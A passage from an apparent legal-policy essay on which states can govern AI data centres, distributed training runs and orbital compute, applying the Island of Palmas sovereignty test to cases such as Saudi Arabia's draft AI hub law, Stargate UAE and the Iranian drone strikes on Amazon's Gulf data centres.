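| Extended | An outside operator whose compliance the foreign government guarantees | That government's | A bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | For customers' files, the law of the country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Approval by a Saudi regulator |

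The private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement. Its premises and staff would have immunities similar to diplomatic ones, though O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, notes that Saudi officials could enter during a national emergency as well as a fire. A government can interpret "national emergency" much more broadly than "fire".

The virtual hub would be more useful to a foreign regulator. Suppose the French developer rented computing from a Saudi provider and chose French law. A French court could order the provider to preserve or disclose the developer's files, which would probably include its weights, and the Saudi authorities would help to enforce the order. France would then not need to argue, as American prosecutors did about the emails in Dublin, that an order to a company involves no action on foreign soil. But the orders O'Connell describes are to produce, disclose or preserve files,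 so it is unclear whether a French court could also stop a training run.

The draft would give the foreign state's courts "exclusive jurisdiction" over the customer's files, but Saudi Arabia can give up only its own claims. If the provider were the Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company, the CLOUD Act would still cover files that the parent controlled. An agreement between two states cannot take away a third state's rights, just as the Treaty of Paris could not in the Palmas case.

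Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could also cancel any agreement or approval to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* reports that the protections would then last another 120 days, or longer if the notice allowed, so that customers could move out. That may be enough time to copy a set of weights to another country, but it is very little time to find a new site with enough power for thousands of chips. A developer in the middle of a training run would probably have to stop.

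The consultation closed on 14 May 2025. The World Economic Forum still described the proposal as a draft in May 2026, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that it has not become law.

### The World Economic Forum's framework

The World Economic Forum's May 2026 paper, written with the consultancy Bain, offers governments a voluntary framework for negotiating what it calls digital embassies. The framework covers political commitment, the legal basis of the agreement, data handling, technical safeguards and daily operation. It recommends that the two countries agree which data may go abroad, record every request for access, and let an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the audits. It also recommends that the guest country practise moving its work elsewhere, and notes that the guest may need a guarantee that the host will not take back computing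 power when local demand rises.

The legal basis for a digital embassy can be a treaty, as it is for Estonia's, or a law that the host passes by itself, as in Bahrain. Bahrain's law lets foreign states apply their own rules to approved cloud services, and the World Economic Forum gives the example of data in Bahrain that remains under Swiss law. A host can pass a law faster than it can negotiate a treaty with each guest, but it can also repeal the law without the guests' consent.

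The paper presents digital embassies partly as a way for poorer countries to get computing that they cannot build at home. It notes that hosts and guests may be unequal and suggests that a common framework could help, which seems optimistic. Estonia and Luxembourg are both small members of the European Union and NATO, and had other partners to choose from. A country that needs Saudi electricity and Saudi-owned chips has much less chance of getting 120 days' notice extended to two years, even if a voluntary framework recommends it. Under a weak agreement, the guest at least learns in advance when it might have to leave, but a government that would be ruined by leaving cannot rely much on its right to object.

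The framework also focuses far more on protecting the guest from the host than on checking what the guest does. It recommends independent audits and "appropriate AI safety evaluations", but does not specify who could stop a dangerous training run. Saudi Arabia's draft partly addresses this for virtual hubs by letting the Saudi authorities act if they reasonably believe that a customer's files could harm the kingdom or another state. That power makes the hub less attractive to a foreign government with secrets to keep, because a host cannot supervise what happens inside and also promise complete inviolability.

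### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) chose a different arrangement for the largest AI project in the Gulf. Their presidents attended its launch in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announces a data centre of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, within a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium under a new technology partnership between the two governments.

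G42 is building the one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate with chips from Nvidia, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*. The companies' announcements do not name the landowner, but ownership of the land would not affect the UAE's sovereignty over it. The UAE is also closely involved in the project, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

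Washington published only an outline of its security terms. The two governments were to jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to stop chips being diverted to other countries, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

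Luxembourg agreed to keep its own officials out of Estonia's data embassy, whereas the UAE agreed to let the United States help decide who may use a data centre on Emirati land. The UAE's consent gives American control a firmer legal basis in Abu Dhabi than in Johor, where it rests only on the origin of the chips. The UAE also had bargaining power, because it had money and energy that American companies wanted. But the United States can ask for new conditions each time it licenses new chips for the campus.

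The project is still mostly a building site. In December 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that workers had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus. By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that those 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026.

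Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that construction continued during the Iran war, with extra measures to protect the workers. The war has nevertheless changed the design. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) explains that smaller, fortified sites would replace the single campus of about ten square miles. Splitting the campus should make the computing harder to destroy, but it may also make it less suitable for the largest, tightly synchronised training runs.

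### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war that began on 28 February 2026 gave the UAE good reason to reconsider. America and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing drones and missiles at targets across the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 2 March Amazon announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE, and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps in the region stopped working properly.

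Those facts come from the company that owns the buildings and are not in serious doubt. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* dates the strikes in the UAE to 1 March, but some later accounts give 2 March, the day of Amazon's announcement. Later Iranian attacks in March and April did more damage to Amazon's sites in Bahrain, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

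Iran's reasons are less certain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. But Just Security notes that the drone there may have had another target. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, but no public evidence shows that it used these buildings. It generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on American bases.

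An army may attack a data centre only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The attacker must establish this beforehand, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to discover what was inside. If a data centre does serve an army, its other customers are in danger too. In the view of the United States and Israel, the whole building becomes a military target, and an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers in it as civilian damage. The Red Cross disagrees and says the attacker must weigh the harm to those servers.

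#### Who has to protect a foreign-run data centre

Iran is responsible for its attacks on the buildings, but under the duty that Huber attached to sovereignty, the UAE and Bahrain had to protect foreigners' rights on their territory. The United States may choose to defend American companies abroad, but it generally has no legal duty to do so. It would also need the UAE's consent to place missile batteries around a data centre in Dubai.

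The host must take reasonable care, but it does not have to guarantee safety. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) explains that investment treaties often promise foreign companies "full protection and security", which requires due diligence. In a 1990 case, arbitrators ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a foreign investor whose shrimp farm had been destroyed during an operation against rebels. They found that the state had failed to take sensible precautions, though they rejected the argument that it was liable for any harm to the farm. Bahrain would have a much better defence, because another state was attacking it with drones and missiles.

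Amazon's treaty rights are limited in any case. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) examines the war-damage clause in the investment treaty between the United States and Bahrain. Bahrain must pay if its own forces requisition an investment or destroy it unnecessarily. If an enemy causes the damage, Bahrain only has to treat Amazon as well as it treats local and other foreign companies. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE, where Iran hit two of the three buildings.

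A data embassy agreement can make the host's duty clearer. Luxembourg must protect Estonia's servers to the same standard as its own, and its government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's standards for physical security. Luxembourg must therefore guard a room that it has largely lost the right to enter. This is reasonable for stored archives, but less so if the guest might run military software, because the host would share the danger but could not find out about it. Gulf states could ask foreign operators to declare military customers, or to serve them from separate buildings, as Hickey and colleagues advise companies to do where possible.

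The strikes also weaken one of the main arguments for data embassies, that they keep a country's services running after a disaster at home. Bahrain's law could keep a foreign state's data under that state's own rules, but it could not protect the data from drone attacks. Amazon told customers in the Gulf to move their work to other regions. A government with a second copy of its data elsewhere could do that quickly, but a developer with one large training cluster in the Gulf could not.

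### Data centres in orbit

A satellite has no host state that could cut off its power or send inspectors. In early 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission to approve a network of up to a million solar-powered satellites for AI computing. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that such satellites could end up beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena.

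Orbital computing is not yet a practical way to escape regulation on the ground, because so far it consists of plans and small tests. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the chip would need about 800 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

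The law on who has authority over a satellite is also fairly clear. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has an object on its register "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in space. Another state cannot gain this authority by taking over the satellite. If hackers working for another government seized an American satellite by radio and ran it for ten years, it would still be under American jurisdiction.

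Under a 1975 convention, only a launching state may register a space object, so a company cannot choose any register it likes, though shipowners often can. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the French developer bought a launch from Florida, France and the United States might both qualify and would then have to agree which of them should register the satellite.

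The register is a less certain guide to jurisdiction when a satellite changes owner in orbit. A Dutch company took over several satellites in 1998. The Netherlands later told the United Nations that it was not their launching state and would not register them, though it accepted that it had jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII. This solution was sensible, but it does not follow from the treaty's wording, and sales of orbital data centres could often raise the same problem.

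The JURIST article is right that no foreign court can seize a server in orbit, but it exaggerates the legal vacuum. SpaceX has offices, ground stations and customers on Earth, so an American court can order it to hand over data, and the EU can fine it for breaking rules that apply to its sales in Europe. Article VI of the treaty requires states to authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space, which is more than any treaty requires of them for data centres on the ground.

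Nobody can inspect the chips once the satellite is in orbit, so a regulator would have to examine the hardware before launch and then rely on the operator's reports and data from the satellite. The JURIST article proposes building monitoring software into the hardware, which might work if foreign governments could trust whoever designed it. For an American satellite, the United States would probably be the state of registry and the home of both the operator and the chip supplier. Moving computing into orbit would therefore strengthen American control and leave other countries with little influence except over sales in their own markets.

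The Palmas test would give Estonia no claim to the room in Luxembourg, even if it ran its servers there openly for a hundred years without objection, because Estonia is there by permission and not in its own right. The test does not apply in space, since the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to acquire territory by use or occupation.

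## One training run in several countries

A training run on the ground can have several host states, whereas a satellite has none. Each state can cut the power to the site in its territory, but the developer's other sites may be able to continue the run, depending mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

### How distant sites train one model

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step the chips process a batch of text, work out how every weight should change, and pool their results before starting the next. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre, but ordinary internet connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Over a home connection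 that uploads 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

The usual solution is to exchange results much less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. It repeats the following round until the model is finished:

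1. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model and its own part of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version to every site.

If there are *k* sites, the shared model starts the round with weights θ, and site *i* finishes with weights θᵢ, the average change is:

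Δ = (1/*k*) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

The system then moves θ in the direction that Δ indicates. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which gave better results than plain averaging.

In the main experiment, eight copies of a small model with 150 million weights exchanged their changes every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between them by a factor of 500. The finished model predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same amount of computation. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the error measure by only 2.9%.

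Later work found that the method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that a run over 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a conventional one. A developer with three or four large sites would lose much less.

### INTELLECT-1 and other open networks

The company Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that the method works across borders. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 contributors lent chips in five countries in North America, Europe and Asia to train a model with 10 billion weights. The run lasted 42 days and used a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At its peak it used 112 H100s in 14 servers.

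Each server worked alone for about 38 minutes before exchanging data with the others. The exchange typically took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States, just over six minutes when some were in Europe, and nearly eight when some were in Asia too. The chips therefore spent 96%, 86% and 83% of their time calculating, respectively. The lost time was due to slow long-distance connections, not to crossing borders.

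Servers joined and left during the run, which began with four. Each new server first downloaded the complete model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Losing a single server caused little trouble, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the team resumed from a saved copy of the model.

The resulting model had modest capabilities. It scored 37.5% on a standard test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 13B, a slightly larger model from 2023 trained on twice as much text, scored 54.8%.

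Several larger runs have followed. A common estimate of the calculation is six operations for each weight and each token, which gives these totals:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
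| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind as of March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged heavily compressed changes to the model in about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Consilience, which accepted only approved participants, did no better than guessing on the general knowledge test.

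It would be hard to say which states hosted Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from their identities on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which do not show what country each participant is in. But the run depended on Cloudflare, a company with its headquarters in San Francisco, for the online storage through which participants exchanged their changes to the model. An American court could have ordered Cloudflare to close the accounts, although the organisers could probably have moved to another provider.

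Networks like these can also do later stages of training. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, was made by further training an existing Chinese model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced the better answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) says this work suits distant machines because they can produce answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, the machines that produced the answers used about four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. A law that defined training as only the updating of weights could therefore miss most of the computing in such a run.

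All these projects remain far behind the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models at the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B did not narrow that gap. The compute used by open networks had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier training, so the networks would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold but well short of the frontier.

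### Linked campuses of a single company

Frontier developers have a different reason to divide a run: a single site may not have enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place in the United States, but easier to find across several counties or states. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that companies such as Google and Cisco are working on networks to link sites across regions.

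These campuses share little with an open network except the mathematics, because one company decides what every site does and can lay its own cables between them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, therefore separate two terms that people often confuse, calling training across several clusters "distributed" and training on a community's pooled machines "decentralised". A government with questions about a distributed run knows which company to call, but for a decentralised run it may have to question dozens of strangers.

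Google tested a new version of DiLoCo for its own data centres in 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Existing connections between data centres can often provide that speed. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same kind of link.

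*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which the sites no longer wait for each other. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and sends its changes to a central coordinator, which can update the shared model even if only one group has reported. A group that fails drops out, and when it returns it gets the current weights from another group. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the new method kept 88% of the computing capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional method that also adapts to failures.

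Google designed this to cope with broken hardware, but a police raid on one site would affect the run in much the same way as a breakdown. A developer can also add capacity in the middle of a run. In one experiment on a small model, temporarily raising the number of groups from four to sixteen cut training time by 38% without making the model worse. A developer that lost a site in one country could use the same technique to add chips in another, if it had any to spare.

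No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has yet divided one large training run between countries. Google's four regions were all in the United States, and its 12-billion-parameter model was small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a run using ten gigawatts could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. The United States is large enough for a developer to find a dozen sites there.

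The technical obstacles to training a model across borders are now fairly small for a company that controls all the sites, as INTELLECT-1 showed on a much smaller scale. The cost of new sites, export rules and the risk of storing valuable weights abroad are more likely to keep frontier runs in one country. These constraints could change quickly if a developer ran short of power at home and already had a large campus somewhere like Abu Dhabi.

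### A run divided among three states

Suppose a developer in state A trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. It does 60% of the calculation in A, 25% in B and 15% in C, and every site has a complete copy of the model. Halfway through, one of the three states cuts the power to the site on its territory. If the other two sites continue at their normal speed and the developer finds no replacement chips, the results are as follows:

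| State | Calculation planned there | Above 10^25 on its own? | Delay if it cuts the power on day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 75 days |
| B | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes | about 17 days |
| C | 0.75 × 10^25 | No | about 9 days |

If C's law covered only runs with more than 10^25 operations on its own territory, it would not apply to this run, although the model's training took five times that many in total. The developer could avoid such laws everywhere by doing exactly 10^25 operations in each of five countries. The EU's threshold includes operations in every country, so it does not have this gap.

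C's share is still a large industrial operation. An H100 working at 40% of its theoretical speed does about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so C would have about 2,200 H100s. C's government would probably know about the building, since the operator needs electricity and permits. But it might not know that the chips were working on a frontier model, because it couldn't tell from the building what was happening in A and B.

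#### Stopping the run

C can certainly stop its own share of the training, but this would delay the model by only nine days. The sites in A and B would keep running without a pause if the developer used Google's newer method. With an older method, the developer might have to return to a saved copy of the model, as Prime Intellect did when it lost a third of its servers, and repeat some of the work. B is in a similar position, though it could delay the model for longer.

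B would have more power if the coordinator were in B. The coordinator holds the shared model and merges the changes from every site, so seizing it would interrupt the exchange among all three. It runs on ordinary processors, so a law that covered only large collections of AI chips would not apply to it. B might not keep this power for long, because the developer could easily rent ordinary processors in A and set up another coordinator from a saved copy.

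A has the best chance of stopping the whole run. It hosts most of the chips, and as the developer's home state it can also order the company to stop work in B and C. If the company refused, A could still shut down 60% of the calculation and punish the people in charge.

#### Taking a copy

C may gain more from seizing the weights than from stopping the run. Because each site trains the complete model, C has a full set of weights on its territory even though it does only 15% of the work. Its police could therefore seize as complete a model as A's police could. The copy would lack only the other sites' training updates since the last exchange.

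Cutting the power first could spoil this plan. The working copy of the weights is in the chips' memory, which loses its contents without power, so C would have to find a copy the operator had saved to disk. The operator might have encrypted that copy and kept the key in A. A state that wants the weights therefore has to enter the hall while the machines are running, and it may need help from the people who run them.

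A half-trained model may also be of limited use. If C kept the 2,200 chips and tried to finish the training alone, it would need about 333 days to do the work all three sites could have done in 50. It would also need the developer's software and the rest of the training data. A copy taken on day 99 would be far more valuable, and C could use it almost at once.

Some open networks avoid this problem by dividing the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier volunteer run in which every participant had a copy of the weights, and proposes a design in which nobody does. *Agora* (2026) reports a run of this general kind, Pluralis-8B, which used 330 contributors' machines, most of them consumer graphics cards, over 40 days. Each machine worked on one part of the model, so no party had all the weights. If the developer in the example divided its model this way among the three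 states, C could seize only a fragment. But each site would then depend on the others for every calculation, so C could cause much more disruption by cutting the power, unless another site had the same fragment.

The way a developer divides a run therefore affects what each state can do to it. If every country holds a full copy of the model, a small host can take the model but can hardly delay the run. If each country holds only one fragment, a host can delay the run but can take only its fragment. A developer that distrusted its hosts might prefer fragments, although a frontier company would probably find it simpler to keep the whole run in its home country.

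### What oversight would require

Researchers broadly agree that dividing a training run makes computing harder to regulate, but they disagree about how much harder. Kryś and colleagues identify a risk of "compute structuring", which means arranging a run so that no part of it crosses a legal threshold, much as criminals divide cash into deposits too small for a bank to report. They also expect such runs to be harder to detect and shut down. They think export controls would remain useful, which seems right, since somebody has to buy the chips wherever they end up.

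A sensible remedy for structuring is to make operators register their hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends combining rules about models with a duty to register any cluster above a certain computing speed or amount of memory. In the example, C could then know about the 2,200 chips before the run began, whatever share of the run's computation they later performed. The threshold would have to be low enough to cover sites of that size, but a threshold that low would also cover universities and ordinary companies.

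Registration in C would reveal the hardware but not the run's total of 5 × 10^25. C could require the developer to report the whole run as a condition of operating there, with a good legal basis because part of the run takes place on its territory. But it could not inspect the sites in A and B to check the figure. The three governments would have to exchange their records, or agree that A will verify the total for all of them. The American rule on renting chips adds linked data centres together, and a government that applied a similar rule across borders would need the same kind of information.

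More pessimistically, control over computing may stop working altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a decentralised run as having no off switch, since a regulator has no single point to act on. It also discusses the scholar Mueller's argument that AI computing is just ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he thinks unrealistic. If distributed training keeps growing, within a decade regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier runs.

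Mueller's argument is stronger for small models than for frontier ones. A network of home computers is hard to tell apart from other internet traffic, but the example above needs about 14,600 H100s for 100 days, and the few companies that can assemble that many are well known. The claim that there is no off switch does not fit a company's linked campuses, because an order to head office can stop every site. Even Covenant-72B depended on one company's storage. Transformer reaches a similar judgment in its title, which fairly includes the word "yet". Epoch AI expects open networks to trail the frontier by a moderate distance, so governments would still be unable to regulate models below a certain size through large data centres.

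### What the states would be disputing

A tribunal that had to decide which state governed this run would first need to know what "the run" was. Palmas was an island with a known position, and Huber required evidence about that island in particular. The parts of a training run move at very different speeds:

- The land and the grid connection do not move at all.
- The chips can move, but the operator has to dismantle the servers, ship them and find another hall with enough power, and may need an export licence.
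- The work can shift to another site within hours if there are spare chips there.
- The weights can leave almost immediately. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a link of five gigabits a second, like the fastest in Google's test, a copy would reach another country in less than an hour.

If the tribunal chose the chips, each of the three states would have a clear claim to its own share, but that would not settle who could regulate the finished model. If it chose the calculation, A would have the largest part, but only while the developer left it there. INTELLECT-1 grew from four servers to fourteen during its 42 days, so the distribution of the work depended on the date. Huber's critical date would fix a moment for judging the claims, but the developer could still move the work the next day.

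Once training ends, the weights matter most, but they are the least suited to an exclusive claim. If C seizes a copy, A and B still have theirs. A tribunal could award the servers in C to one party, but awarding it the weights would mean little unless every other holder deleted its copy, which would be hard to verify.

It would be more practical to attach each legal duty to the part of the run it concerns. Each host state could register the chips and set security rules for the copy on its territory, and A could make the developer report the total computation. The states would not have to agree on who governs the whole run, but they would still need an agreement on sharing information and on what happens if one of them wants to stop.

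The Palmas test would confirm that A, B and C each govern the land under their own data centres, which none of them disputes. It does not determine who governs the run itself, because it depends on there being a fixed place that only one state can have. The training work can move between countries within hours, and all three states can have the model at the same time.

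## The conditions of the Palmas test compared across the cases

A divided training run has no fixed place for a tribunal to award, and in the other modern cases nobody doubted who owned the land. The Palmas test, applied literally, therefore only confirms what everyone already accepts. Huber's conditions might still help a tribunal, or governments negotiating a treaty, to decide by analogy which state has the best claim to regulate a data centre, a cluster of chips or a model.

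No author appears to have proposed this for AI compute. Lawyers who write about cyberspace cite the award for its definition of sovereignty, not for its way of choosing between rival claimants. Tsagourias (2018), in *Law, borders and the territorialisation of cyberspace*, quotes Huber on how sovereignty divides the world among states. He concludes that a state has sovereignty over the computers and people on its territory and over the effects of online activity there. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a reference entry from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also takes its definition from the award. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) cites Huber too, but explores other solutions, such as the "functional equivalent of the border", an American doctrine that treats places such as inland international airports as borders.

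### The case for borrowing the test

Huber preferred real government to claims on paper. Suppose Norway and Canada both require safety checks on large training runs. Norwegian inspectors visit the hall every three months and read the logs, while Canada has never written to the operator about the checks. A test based on Huber's reasoning would favour Norway and give Canada a reason to start enforcing its own law. The ordinary rules of jurisdiction don't give Canada that incentive, because it has the same authority over its companies whether or not it uses that authority.

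Under the test, a state's right to govern a place also comes with a duty to protect other states' rights there. For example, a host state that wanted other governments to respect its authority over a data centre would have to stop people from using the machines to attack a hospital abroad.

Silence also counts against a state under the Palmas test, so a government that dislikes a foreign rule has to object early, and other governments soon learn whether the rule is contested. Huber was also willing to rank two incomplete claims, which would be useful for AI because most AI laws are only a few years old and few states could show a complete record of supervision.

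Some of these benefits are available without the Palmas test. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. In many areas of law, silence can amount to acquiescence. The test would add a preference for the state that actually supervises, and a way to choose when no claim is complete.

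### How the modern claims compare

The table shows how far the main claims meet Huber's conditions. A claim meets the critical date condition if there is a clear moment at which to judge it.

| Claim | Definite object | Acts of a state | Continuous | Without protest | Open | Clear critical date | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, as home state, over the emails in Dublin | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
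| United States, as supplier state, over chips rented abroad | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU, as market state, over models trained elsewhere | Partly | Yes | Too early to say | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| China over the sale of Manus | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Barely | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates, as host state, over the Abu Dhabi campus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed so far | Over the land |
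| State C, as host of part of a divided training run | Its own site only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but soon out of date | Over the land |

#### A definite object

Huber established which island the Dutch papers described before he weighed them as evidence. A data centre is easy to identify, and so is a chip, which has a serial number. A model is harder to identify because developers keep updating it and customers adapt it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. China's order is the least definite because it prohibited a sale without specifying whether the authorities were protecting software, data or a team of engineers.

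#### Acts that only a state performs

Every state in the table has acted as only a state can, by issuing warrants, licences, fines, permits or prohibitions. This condition therefore excludes the companies but doesn't help to choose among the states. In the data that Richardson and colleagues collected, American companies had some role in projects worth 68% of the total investment, but the US government directly sponsored only 0.8% of the projects. Most of the American presence in foreign data centres is commercial and would not meet the condition.

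A state can display authority from a distance, as Denmark did by making laws for a coast where few Danes lived. The American chip rule names Malaysia, much as the turtle ordinance of 1917 named Sipadan. But the United States does not claim to be Malaysia's government, so it did not issue the rule with the intention to act as sovereign there.

#### Continuity

Host states have the best record, because a large data centre needs police, roads, tax officials and a grid connection all year. Home states come next, since they have always regulated their own companies.

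A short and inconsistent record weakens the American claim over rented chips. The United States has controlled re-exports for decades, but from 2009 its export bureau held that renting out computing power needed no licence. The new rule took effect on the day it was published, as Morrison Foerster notes, so it has hardly any history. A tribunal would probably hold the bureau's earlier position against the United States, just as the ICJ counted Nigeria's past treatment of Bakassi as Cameroonian against Nigeria. The EU has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and China's claim over Manus rests on one order.

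#### Absence of protest

Nobody disputes that the United Arab Emirates may police Abu Dhabi. The supplier state's authority is the most contested. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures two days before the chip rule took effect. American officials have long complained about European technology rules, usually as burdensome or unfair to American companies, but they seldom deny that the EU may set conditions for sales in its own market.

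A host state can protect its position with little effort by refusing a small request early on. According to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*, the Philippine government rejected an American request for diplomatic immunity at the planned site north of Manila. If Spain had sent the Dutch a similar refusal about Palmas, Huber could not have relied on Spain's silence.

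#### Openness

The United States and the EU publish their rules. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the chip rule in a press release that linked to the full text. But China gave no reasons for its order on Manus, and the United States published only an outline of its security terms with the Emirates.

The condition that a state display its authority openly would matter more for compute than it did for Palmas. Huber thought that a state could hardly govern an inhabited territory in secret for long, but a state can exercise power over computers secretly. An American court can forbid a cloud company to tell a customer about an order for the customer's data, and an intelligence service can copy model weights without the owner noticing. A version of the test for compute should therefore count only rules and orders that other states had a fair chance to discover.

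#### A critical date

Most of these disputes have an obvious date, such as the day a judge issued the warrant or a developer put its model on sale. The Manus dispute has several possible dates, because the early research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta took place at different times. An early date would help China much more than a late one.

Delay is a bigger difficulty. Huber gave his award 22 years after General Wood's visit, and the argument over the Dublin emails lasted more than four years without a final ruling. Operators replace chips after a few years, and a developer can copy weights in an hour. By the time a tribunal had decided which country had the best claim when a training run began, the operator might have scrapped the machines.

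#### Exclusivity

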